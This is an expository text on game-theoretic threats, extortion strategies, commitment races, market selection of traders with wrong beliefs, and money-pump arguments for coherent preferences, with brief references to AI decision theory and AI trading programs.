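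Suppose an entrant gains 0.5 if the store shares the market, loses 0.5 if the store fights, and gets 0 by staying out. The ordinary store gets 2 in a market nobody enters, 0 if it shares and −1 if it fights. Entrants initially put the chance of a strong store at 1 in 1,000. An entrant will come in only if it expects a fight at most half the time, so each fight at least doubles later entrants' estimate of the chance that the store is strong. Ten doublings would bring that estimate above 100%, which is impossible, so only about the last ten entrants can ever have a reason to enter. While more than ten markets remain, the ordinary store would certainly fight any entrant, so nobody enters. In a chain of 100 markets, the store keeps 91 to itself and earns 182 on average, whereas in Selten's version it earns nothing. If the chance were 1 in a million, the threat would still work until about 20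 markets remained.

Near the end, the ordinary store starts choosing at random whether to fight. In a shorter example from Kreps and Wilson, the store initially has a 1 in 10 chance of being strong. When three markets remain, an ordinary store fights one time in three. A strong store always fights, so the entrant expects a fight 40% of the time, which is too low to deter it. If the store fights, the estimated chance that it is strong rises from 10% to 25%, and the next entrant expects to do equally well by entering or staying out.

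Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result. In their model, fighting always costs the store money, but entrants think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every time, instead of calculating. Even as this chance shrinks toward zero, a fight still deters later entrants. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used in price wars against newcomers, though they admit that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to scare off future rivals. They also mention the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, which may have persuaded the company to stay out of New York City.

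In both models, a perfectly calculating store profits when entrants merely suspect that it isn't calculating. An agent that really is irrational therefore has no special advantage over one that pretends well. Irrationality may even be a handicap, because in Kreps and Wilson's model a store that shares a market once proves that it is calculating, and every later entrant comes in. An erratic agent could share a market by accident and lose its reputation, although entrants who knew that it was erratic might infer less from a single lapse.

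Kreps and Wilson also suspect that one can get almost any outcome from such a model by choosing the right small doubt. If entrants suspected that the store was generous, for example, the store might benefit from building a different reputation. The models show that a threat can work even when carrying it out would be irrational, but not how often real opponents have the doubts that make it work.

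### Extortion with a memory of one round

An extortioner doesn't need a reputation if its opponent can learn from experience that giving in earns it more than resisting. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that ensure this using only the outcome of the last round. One of them guarantees that the extortioner gains three times as much as its opponent, measured from the mutual defection payoff of 1. This multiple is called the extortion factor.

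| Last moves (extortioner, opponent) | Extortioner's gain | Opponent's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × opponent's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works because each number in the fourth column, divided by 26, is the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. After mutual cooperation, that chance drops from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. The changes in the other rows are −13/26, 7/26 and 0. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because the extortioner can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever. So the fourth column must average zero too, and the extortioner's average gain is three times the opponent's whatever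 the opponent does. Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, which is why strategies of this family are called zero-determinant strategies.

The opponent does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so the opponent averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner about 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both average 1. A higher extortion factor raises the extortioner's payoff, but it can't exceed 13/3, the same ceiling as for the blackmailing machine.

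A longer memory doesn't help the opponent. Press and Dyson prove that any strategy using a longer history gives the same average result against the extortioner as some strategy using only the last round. Learning by trial and error doesn't help either. They simulated an opponent that kept making small changes to raise its own score, against an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94.

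An opponent that realises it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate, hoping that the extortioner will settle for less. The two are then playing an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. But as Press and Dyson point out, refusing helps only if the extortioner notices and can change its strategy. An extortioner that can't adapt is therefore harder to resist than one that can.

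People don't always respond to extortion as the theory assumes. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues in which extortion subdued human players but generous strategies earned more. Participants cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones. The 2015 paper reports that extortion earned more than generosity, and suggests that the earlier participants may have had too little opportunity to learn. Preferring to lose money rather than be cheated may be irrational in a single game, but it protects people against extortioners who can adapt.

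Extortioners also do badly against each other. Since they never cooperate after mutual defection, two of them end up defecting forever and get 1 each per round. Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that this keeps extortion from taking over a population. When nearly everyone extorts with a factor of 3, a rare cooperator gets about 1.91 per round while the extortioners around it get about 1. If strategies with higher payoffs spread, cooperators will become more common.

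Adami and Hintze found the same problem with another zero-determinant strategy, which fixes the opponent's average payoff at 2. They set it against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant player wins every match, averaging about 2.45 to Pavlov's 2. But two zero-determinant players get only 2 each, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. In their calculations, Pavlov drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction even when 90% of the population started with that strategy.

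Extortioners could escape this by recognising each other and cooperating. Adami and Hintze calculate that a payoff-fixing strategy with this ability beats players who always defect once it makes up more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, the threshold rises to about 69%. But this argument applies to strategies that spread by imitation or reproduction. A single extortioner with no copies never faces itself, and can keep exploiting opponents who have no one else to deal with.

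Success also depends on the other players. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every setting.

### How errors weaken threats

A threat works only if the agent making it treats opponents better for giving in than for refusing. An agent that makes mistakes will sometimes punish opponents who gave in and reward those who refused, which reduces the difference in treatment.

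If the four-state blackmailing machine mistakes cooperation for defection 5% of the time, an opponent who always cooperates gets about 1.39 per round instead of 1.5, because it is sometimes punished by mistake. That is still more than the 1 it would get by always defecting. But if the machine misreads a quarter of all cooperative moves, always cooperating is no better for the opponent than always defecting, and the blackmail no longer works.

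Errors disrupt extortion more easily. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* defines extortion by a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating, and slips change those probabilities. Suppose the extortioner in the table makes the opposite of its intended move in 5% of rounds. An opponent who always cooperates then gets 1.82 per round, and one who always defects gets 1.36 because it profits when the extortioner cooperates by accident. Giving in therefore earns the opponent only 0.46 more per round than defecting, about half the previous gain. Against the constant defector, the extortioner gets 0.91, less than its opponent. No choice of probabilities can prevent this, since any slip into cooperation puts the extortioner behind a player who always defects.

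Slips also limit a player's ability to fix the opponent's payoff. Press and Dyson show that an error-free player can set it anywhere from 1 to 3. If the player slips in 5% of rounds, a constant defector will get 5 instead of 1 in at least 5% of rounds, so the defector's average can't fall below 1.2. A constant cooperator will get 0 instead of 3 in at least 5% of rounds, so the cooperator's average can't rise above 2.85. The enforceable range therefore shrinks to between 1.2 and 2.85. Hao, Rong and Zhou (*Extortion under uncertainty*, 2015) and Mamiya and Ichinose (*Zero-determinant strategies under observation errors in repeated games*, 2020) treat the problem more generally and also find that noise narrows the enforceable range.

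Mistakes do the most damage when both players retaliate. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that one mistaken defection can set off a series of retaliations. The players then take turns defecting, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 per round. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. Over a very long game, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, which gives them an average of 2.25. The average is the same whether they make a mistake once in a hundred rounds or once in a million, because rarer mistakes disrupt cooperation less often but also restore it less often.

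An enforcer can break this cycle by letting some defections pass. A defection gains the opponent 2 extra points at once, and a retaliation takes away 3 in the next round, so the threat still deters if the enforcer overlooks fewer than a third of defections. Limited agents can therefore enforce cooperation despite their errors, but only with milder threats than a flawless agent could use.

### When both sides commit

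Kreps and Wilson also studied a case in which both sides can make threats. A chain store faces the same entrant again and again, and each suspects that the other may enjoy fighting. Both therefore have a reputation to defend, and they may keep losing money for a long time, each hoping that the other will give up first.

Who gives way depends on both reputation and stakes. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, and each side thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other is strong. In the version of the model where both can act at any moment, an ordinary entrant gives up immediately about 97% of the time, because the store stands to gain more than the entrant does relative to what it loses by fighting. In the remaining cases a war of attrition starts, and an ordinary player on either side can expect no net gain from continuing. If neither side has an advantage initially,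 the expected losses from fighting equal everything the winner stands to gain.

A player may try to avoid a conflict by making a commitment it can't undo. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if neither does, both lose 10. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. But if both lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

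A driver in a game of chicken may decide to lock the wheel even knowing that both drivers will crash if the other does the same. Suppose there is a probability x that the other driver has already locked the wheel, and that otherwise the other driver will swerve. The average payoff is (1 − x) − 10x for locking and −x for swerving, so locking is better whenever x is below 10%. Two drivers who each put the risk at 5% will both lock their wheels and crash. Someone who habitually underestimates the chance that a rival has already locked the wheel will make this mistake often.

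In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose actions based on their consequences may want to commit as early as possible, but that commitments made too soon can be disastrous. He calls such situations commitment races. He is concerned with advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by changing their own programs.

Better foresight doesn't necessarily help in such a race. A driver who correctly predicts that the other will lock the wheel has to swerve, just as the unlimited player had to accept the blackmailing machine's terms. This tempts agents to commit before working out what the other side will do. A careless agent can beat a careful one this way, but if both agents commit carelessly, they will crash.

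A safer commitment would depend on what the other side does. For instance, a driver could commit to going straight unless the other driver has already locked the wheel. This works if each driver can check the other's wheel in time, but an error-prone agent may misread it. Even a small risk of disaster matters to an agent that enters many such contests. If each has a 2% chance of ending in a crash, the agent has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 of them without one.

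## Whether competition removes agents with wrong beliefs

According to the market selection hypothesis in economics, traders who misjudge the odds gradually lose their money to those who judge them well. Most traders in a large market never meet the people they trade with, so they can't threaten them and can only buy and sell. If the hypothesis holds for competition in general, an agent with wrong beliefs may win for a while but will eventually lose to its rivals.

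The economists Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) gave the argument its classic form. Friedman held that firms prosper if they behave as if they maximised their returns, whether or not their managers calculate anything, and that other firms tend to lose resources. Alchian made a weaker claim. He compared competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). In his version, an agent that reasons badly can still win if its rivals reason worse.

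Surviving can also conflict with pursuing a goal well. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximises its owners' expected dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A firm that keeps more of its earnings serves its owners less well but has a chance of lasting forever.

### How accurate beliefs make money

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, investors can buy tickets that pay €1 on heads and tickets that pay €1 on tails. Investor A correctly believes the chance of heads is 60%, while investor B believes it is 50%. Both reinvest the same fraction of their wealth each round, and both have logarithmic utility, so every doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. Blume and Easley (2008) show in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that such investors divide their money between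 the tickets in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. A spends 60% on heads tickets and 40% on tails tickets, and B spends half on each.

Since both pay the same prices, A's wealth relative to B's changes by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails. Over 100 rounds with 60 heads and 40 tails, it grows by a factor of

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

or about 2% a round. Luck can hide this advantage for a while. If the two start out equally rich, B has about an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, but less than 0.1% after 1,000.

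The price of a heads ticket is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If A and B start out equally rich, the price starts at 55 cents and approaches the correct price of 60 cents as A's share of the wealth grows.

The growth rate of 2% equals the relative entropy of B's beliefs, which measures how badly they fit the true probabilities. If the possible outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and an investor believes in probabilities b₁, b₂ and so on, the relative entropy is

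I = p₁ ln(p₁/b₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/b₂) + …

It is zero for correct beliefs and positive for all others. For B it is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020.

### How patience can outweigh accuracy

The investors may also differ in patience. Economists measure this by a discount factor β, which says how much consumption in the next round counts compared with consumption now. An investor with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95 consumes 5% of their wealth each round and reinvests the other 95%. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

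s = ln β − I

Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with a vanishing share of the wealth. Suppose B is more patient than A:

| Investor | Believed chance of heads | Discount factor | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| B | 50% | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

B's wealth now grows about 1.1% a round relative to A's. The ratio of B's wealth to A's typically triples in 100 rounds and grows more than 50,000-fold in 1,000. The price of a heads ticket settles at 50 cents, which is the wrong price, even though A always knew the right one.

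Investor A hasn't necessarily failed by its own standards, because it wanted to consume early and did. But it has lost nearly all its influence over the market to an investor with less accurate beliefs.

### What the theorems require

Blume and Easley also review the general theorems, including their own first results, from 1992, which concern rules for saving and investing, regardless of why people follow them. If one trader's rule always gives the highest expected growth in wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. A patient investor with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility would follow such a rule. But people with other preferences can rationally follow rules that lead to slower growth, and they can lose out to traders whose rules no rational person would follow.

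Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if investors are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley generalised this in 2006 to all economies where people can bet on every possible outcome (complete markets) and the supply of goods neither grows without limit nor shrinks toward nothing (a bounded supply). Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. If nobody has correct beliefs, the investor whose beliefs are closest to the truth wins, much as in Alchian's race.

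When markets are incomplete, people with correct beliefs may be unable to bet against those who are wrong. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset that doubles the buyer's money each period. One investor knows this, while another always expects the asset to triple their money. The optimist saves more in the hope of these gains, and the realist has no way to bet that they won't come. The two start equally rich, but after ten periods the realist holds less than 2% of their combined wealth.

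In a growing economy, survival also depends on how evenly people want to spread their consumption over time. Someone who doesn't mind waiting for a richer future saves more and can outlast a better-informed rival. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) includes this preference in his survival index, and the investor with the lowest index survives. He finds that if investors' preferences differ even slightly, one with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs may come to dominate the market.

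Yan calculates that selection is "excessively slow" even when all investors have the same preferences. The coin example shows why. If B's estimate of the chance of heads were 59% instead of 50%, its error would be a tenth as large, but the relative entropy would be only about a hundredth as large. A would need nearly 10,000 rounds to gain the 7.5-fold advantage it previously gained in 100. Raising B's discount factor from 0.95 to 0.9503 would be enough to put B ahead.

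The world may also change faster than wealth shifts to people with correct beliefs. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people keep entering the market, and competition fails to remove agents with wrong beliefs. Prices reflect the beliefs of people who got rich by being right earlier, because people whose beliefs are correct today have not yet built up their wealth.

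### Can noise traders prosper?

Economists use the term "noise traders" for people who trade on worthless information or mistaken beliefs. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that such traders could end up with most of the wealth. The noise traders in their model underestimate risk, so they buy more of the risky assets, which pay more on average.

A version of the coin game shows how this kind of mistake can help. Suppose tickets always cost 50 cents, however many people buy them, and everyone reinvests all their money. A cautious investor with correct beliefs might bet only 55% of their wealth on heads, and their wealth would typically grow 1.5% a round. An equally cautious investor who wrongly believed the chance of heads was 69% would bet 60% on heads. Their wealth would typically grow 2% a round, the fastest possible rate, because their mistake makes up for their caution.

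Blume and Easley object that traders in the 1991 model can't affect prices, so they aren't really trading with each other. If noise traders came to own most of the wealth, prices would reflect their errors, and better-informed traders might profit from those errors.

Saving can also reverse the result. Blume and Easley give formulas for a coin game with fixed prices in which people also choose how much to consume. By these formulas, the overoptimistic investor gains about 0.5% a round by betting more boldly but loses about 1.5% by saving less, because someone this cautious saves less when they expect to be rich. The investor with correct beliefs therefore wins. In the example of the asset that doubles people's money, optimism increases saving instead, because those investors have different preferences.

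Higher average returns don't guarantee survival either. At fixed prices of 50 cents, a trader with logarithmic utility who puts the chance of heads at 90% multiplies their wealth by 1.8 after heads and by 0.2 after tails. The average gain is 16% a round, compared with 4% for a trader with correct beliefs. But this average depends on a few extraordinarily lucky traders. The typical trader with this belief loses about a quarter of their wealth each round, and fewer than 1 in 300 have more than they started with after 100 rounds.

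De Long and his co-authors accept that each noise trader's share eventually falls, but argue that the wealth of a lucky few would grow fast enough to increase the group's share. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many noise traders, because in a finite group every member's share eventually falls. This settles what happens in the very long run, but if selection is as slow as Yan calculates, some lucky noise traders may stay rich for a lifetime.

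### Influence without wealth, and survival by luck

A trader who has lost nearly all their wealth can still affect prices. In an example from *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003), a rational trader and a pessimist trade in an economy that lasts 400 periods. The economy tends to grow by 12% per period, but the pessimist thinks it is shrinking by about 1%. By period 100 the rational trader almost certainly holds nearly all the wealth, yet the stock price often fluctuates about five times as much as it would without the pessimist.

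The pessimist influences the stock price by betting on disasters. Goods would be extremely scarce in a disaster, so claims to goods delivered then are valuable even if a disaster is very unlikely, and a little extra demand for those claims can noticeably change today's stock price. With beliefs as pessimistic as these, the influence lasts for about the first third of the economy's life, provided the economy lasts long enough. This influence is far from dominance, because moving the stock price doesn't make anyone do what the pessimist wants.

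Sandroni's result and Blume and Easley's also assume a limited number of traders. *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (Massari 2014, preliminary draft) considers a market with a continuum of traders, which approximates a very large crowd. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a bag of coins with every possible bias. Skilled traders start with no opinion about the bias and learn from the tosses, which is the correct way to reason. Each unskilled trader is convinced of one particular bias and never learns, but together these traders cover every possible bias, so some of them happen to be right from the start.

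If people are less averse to risk than those with logarithmic utility, the skilled group's share of wealth shrinks to zero. Most unskilled traders think prices are wrong, so they save more to profit from this, and the lucky ones end up with nearly all the wealth, though nobody can tell in advance who they will be. The market price still becomes accurate, because the survivors' beliefs fit what has happened. Competition may therefore produce accurate prices without favouring agents who reason well.

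### Learning programs as investors

Automated programs now do much of the trading on large exchanges, and many of them learn as they trade. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) examines which of two kinds of learner survives. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. The other kind is a no-regret learner like those in repeated games, but its regret here is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have achieved.

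They prove that an investor survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount. If a Bayesian's finite list of hypotheses includes the truth, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit. A no-regret learner whose regret keeps growing, even if only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, will therefore disappear from a market that contains such a Bayesian.

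But a Bayesian that makes tiny errors loses to the same no-regret learner. Suppose the true chance of heads is 60%, but the Bayesian considers only 50% and 59%. It soon settles on 59%, and the logarithm of its wealth then falls behind that of an agent who knows the true chance by about 0.0002 per round on average. If the no-regret learner's total shortfall after T rounds is ln T, it will overtake the Bayesian after a little over 50,000 rounds. Easley and colleagues prove that small random errors in updating also make the Bayesian lose, because it never settles on the right answer. An almost perfectly rational agent can therefore lose to one whose method is cruder but more robust.

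They suggest combining the two methods. One of their hybrids never entirely rules out a hypothesis, so it can recover if the world changes. Another uses Bayesian updating but runs a no-regret learner alongside, and switches to that learner if the Bayesian method falls too far behind. These results assume that nobody tries to manipulate prices, though a rich investor might.

Considering too many hypotheses can also be a disadvantage. Blume and Easley report that among Bayesian traders who all eventually learn the truth, those who must estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly, and their share of wealth shrinks toward zero. Each extra quantity divides a trader's relative wealth by roughly √t after t rounds, or about 100 after 10,000 rounds.

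An easier way to learn is to watch other people. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025) finds that the type of investor most likely to survive takes account of others' beliefs, which can be inferred from prices. This works because selection has already reduced the influence of inaccurate investors on the average belief.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, argues that cheaper trading by AI systems need not eliminate traders who follow emotions or rules of thumb. In the model, disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, and the others benefit because disciplined trading keeps prices closer to true values. Each type does better when it is rare, so the two can coexist. In a numerical example, disciplined traders make up 37.5% of the market when their costs are 0.4 higher than the others'. They would take over completely only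 if their costs were at least 0.6 lower than the others'. But if each type mainly harmed the other, whichever was already common enough would take over.

Zhang doesn't test the model against data, and coexistence follows largely from the assumption that the two types help each other. He also assumes that the types spread according to the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Blume and Easley suspect that economists often choose this equation because it is traditional in game theory, not because it describes how traders learn from each other.

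### When overconfidence pays

Some errors may help the agents who make them. Hirshleifer and Luo (2000), in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, study traders who receive real information but overestimate its accuracy. They bet more than rational traders with the same information, so they make more money on average from correcting prices that noise traders have pushed away from their proper values. If too many traders are overconfident, their own bets distort prices, and rational traders profit by betting against them.

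In the long run, the overconfident make up a fraction

a²xvc / (e − c)

of the two groups, or all of them if this exceeds 1. Here a measures risk aversion, x the variance of noise trading and v the variance of the asset's payoff. The true variance of the errors in the traders' information is e, and c is the smaller value that the overconfident believe in. Suppose a, x, v and e are all 1. If the overconfident think the variance is half its true value, they drive out the rational traders completely. If they think it is a quarter, they end up as a third of the two groups. Mild overconfidence therefore does better than extreme overconfidence, but neither kind disappears.

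In this model, a type of trader spreads when people copy whoever made more profit. Traders who take big risks for high average profits do well under that rule, but could still go bankrupt if they had to live off their own winnings. Hirshleifer and Luo also point out that overconfident traders have lower expected utility. They earn more but take risks they wouldn't accept if they knew the true odds.

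Overconfidence may also be an advantage outside markets. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Individuals claim the resource when they think they are stronger, but they misjudge their opponent's strength by a random amount.

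When all misjudgements are the same size, overconfidence is the only stable outcome if r/c, the value of the resource divided by the cost of fighting, is above 3/2. When misjudgements are normally distributed, the threshold is only about 0.7. Overconfidence can then spread even if fighting costs more than the resource is worth, because cautious rivals often leave it unclaimed. Below that threshold underconfidence takes over, and unbiased judgement is stable only when r/c equals the threshold exactly. The bias grows as individuals become more uncertain about their opponents.

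Much of this advantage comes from the rule that individuals follow. Suppose the resource is worth 3, a fight does damage worth 1, and someone correctly thinks they have a 40% chance of winning. Claiming the resource is worth at least 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 on average, so they should claim it even though they are probably weaker. Under the rule, they hold back, and overconfidence corrects this error. An agent that weighed the odds against the stakes would claim the resource without overestimating its strength. The model shows that a bias can improve a crude rule, but not that it beats good reasoning. Johnson and Fowler describe overconfidence as a shortcut that avoids a more demanding calculation.

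### Which real traders give up

Ma, Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues, in *Are the least successful traders those most likely to exit the market?*, examined more than two million trades by 5,164 customers of a British brokerage between 2006 and 2012. The customers were spread traders, who bet on whether a stock index will rise or fall without owning any shares. Only 25% made money on average. The customers won 61% of their trades, but they lost about £143 on the average losing trade and gained only about £70 on the average winning one.

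The least successful traders were more likely to quit than those who broke even, as the selection hypothesis predicts. But the most successful were also more likely to quit, perhaps to protect their winnings. The measure of success was the Sharpe ratio, a trader's average profit divided by how much their profits vary. A ratio of +1 raised the chance of quitting at any given time by 32%, while a ratio of −1 raised it by about 7%. Ma and colleagues found the same V-shaped pattern among 22,481 customers of another British brokerage and 18,910 customers of a South African one.

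These percentages make the effect look larger than it was for most traders. In the main sample, the middle 60% of traders had ratios between −0.19 and 0.02, and across that range the estimated chance of quitting differed by little more than 1%. Poor discipline had a clearer effect, but only when measured in one of three ways. Traders who closed winning positions more readily than losing ones tended to quit sooner, while those who let losses grow large did not. Newer customers were less disciplined than earlier ones, so undisciplined traders kept arriving as others left.

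The theorems assume that successful investors stay in the market and reinvest, so that their wealth gives them growing influence over prices. But many of these traders stopped trading when they were ahead. The study can't show whether they invested their winnings elsewhere. It also assumes that people who stopped trading with one broker had left the market, though the brokers' managers said customers rarely switched.

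### Where wealth stops measuring power

Market models assume that property rights and bets are enforced, so people can lose wealth only by consuming it or making bad trades. Under those rules, an agent's share of wealth is a reasonable measure of what it can obtain, but it is a much poorer measure where rivals can steal, confiscate or fight. In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals have no property rights in what they compete for, so the bolder of two equally strong rivals may get it without a fight.

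Complete markets are especially implausible in struggles for power. Someone who correctly predicts the outcome of a civil war can profit from those who bet wrongly only if they pay. If the people who lost the bet win the war, they may refuse to pay, and no court can make them, so the best forecaster can gain nothing from being right about the most important event.

Spending money to protect wealth affects survival in the same way as impatience. In the original coin example, accurate beliefs gave A an advantage of about 2% a round. If A had to spend 3% of its wealth each round on guards and B did not, A would fall behind.

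Selection also depends on rivals. The economist Stephen Enke, who defended the hypothesis in 1951, applied it only to firms in active competition, not to isolated monopolies. A dominant agent resembles such a monopoly. Competition might stop an agent with wrong beliefs from becoming dominant through trade, but it can't correct one that has already taken power by force or luck, just as it couldn't correct Bostrom's singleton.

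## Inconsistent preferences and weaknesses that rivals can exploit

Traders with wrong beliefs lose money because events keep differing from what they expect, but someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money even while knowing all the facts, by repeatedly paying for trades that return them to where they started. If rivals can set up such trades whenever they like, agents with inconsistent preferences should go broke long before they become dominant.

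### How a money pump works

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and then prefers the sweeter cup. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, the drinker prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

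Suppose the drinker has cup A and 100 coins, and will always pay one coin to swap a cup for one they prefer. A rival has cups B and C and makes three offers:

| Trade | Drinker gives | Drinker gets | Drinker's coins afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and one coin | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and one coin | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and one coin | A | 97 |

Both now have the cups they started with, but the rival has three more coins. After 33 rounds of this, the drinker has one coin left. Decision theorists call such a scheme a money pump.

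The rival has to know the drinker's preferences, because the drinker would refuse the same trades in the opposite order. It also needs cups B and C. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that only someone with access to a rare mineral can exploit an agent's preferences about it. And the rival must be able to repeat the trades, since a single round costs the drinker just three coins.

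The trades can continue only if the drinker neither learns nor looks ahead. A drinker who refused to buy back a cup they had already given up would stop after the second trade. They would be two coins poorer and left with B, which they like less than A, but would lose nothing more.

Looking ahead works better. If the drinker knows that the rival will make exactly these three offers, they can predict that accepting the second would lead them to accept the third and end up with A and 97 coins. They would rather keep C and 99 coins, so they accept only the first offer and pay one coin for a cup they prefer to the one they had.

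### Paying a rival to go away

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard money pump works only on people who make each choice as if no others will follow. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats that version, but he has another that exploits foresight.

The drinker again starts with A. The rival announces three offers in advance and will leave as soon as the drinker accepts one. In the first, the drinker pays a coin and keeps A. If the drinker refuses, the rival will offer a free swap of A for B. If they refuse that too, it will offer a free swap of A for C.

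The drinker reasons backward. They would accept the last offer, because they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. They would rather have A and one coin less, so they pay the coin. They could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but they pay because they know they would accept a later one. With enough such offers, Gustafsson's rival can get more than $1,000,000 at the outset.

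This works only if the drinker believes the rival will make the later offers. It resembles a threat in that respect, though the rival threatens only to offer trades that the drinker will want to accept.

Gustafsson uses these cases to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. He says he isn't trying to show that they tend to have bad effects. His argument doesn't require that anyone is likely to meet an exploiter, because he holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whether they happen to meet one. Showing that incoherent agents can't become dominant would take a further argument that rivals will in fact exploit them.

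### The argument that powerful agents must be coherent

AI researchers have tried to supply that argument. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) traces it to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who claimed that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro expected AI systems to change their own programs to remove such vulnerabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on the website Arbital. He asks why an AI would follow expected utility theory just because academics like it, and answers, roughly, that any agent that avoids defeating its own purposes will look as if it follows the theory.

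Bales sets out a version of the argument based on how people build AI. Developers put a lot of effort into making systems capable, customers and investors favour more capable ones, and AI systems increasingly help improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all this should make systems less exploitable.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. It must be able to compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options must not change which one it prefers (independence). If it ranks B between A and C, it must prefer some gambles between A and C to B, and prefer B to some others (continuity).

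Money pumps also exist for violations of independence. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose this person has a ticket that pays $1 million if a draw succeeds, which it does two times in three. For a dollar, a rival offers to replace the $1 million prize with an even chance of $3 million. That makes the overall chance of $3 million one in three, so the person accepts. If the draw succeeds, they pay another dollar to swap the even chance of $3 million for a certain $1 million. They end up with what the original ticket would have given them, less one dollar if the draw fails and two if it succeeds. This simple version works only against someone who doesn't look ahead, but Gustafsson again has one that works against someone who does.

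For agents who violate continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance, however tiny, of a certain bad outcome. A rival can collect the penny, but it has to take on the risk itself, and the agent gets something in return.

### Escaping the pump

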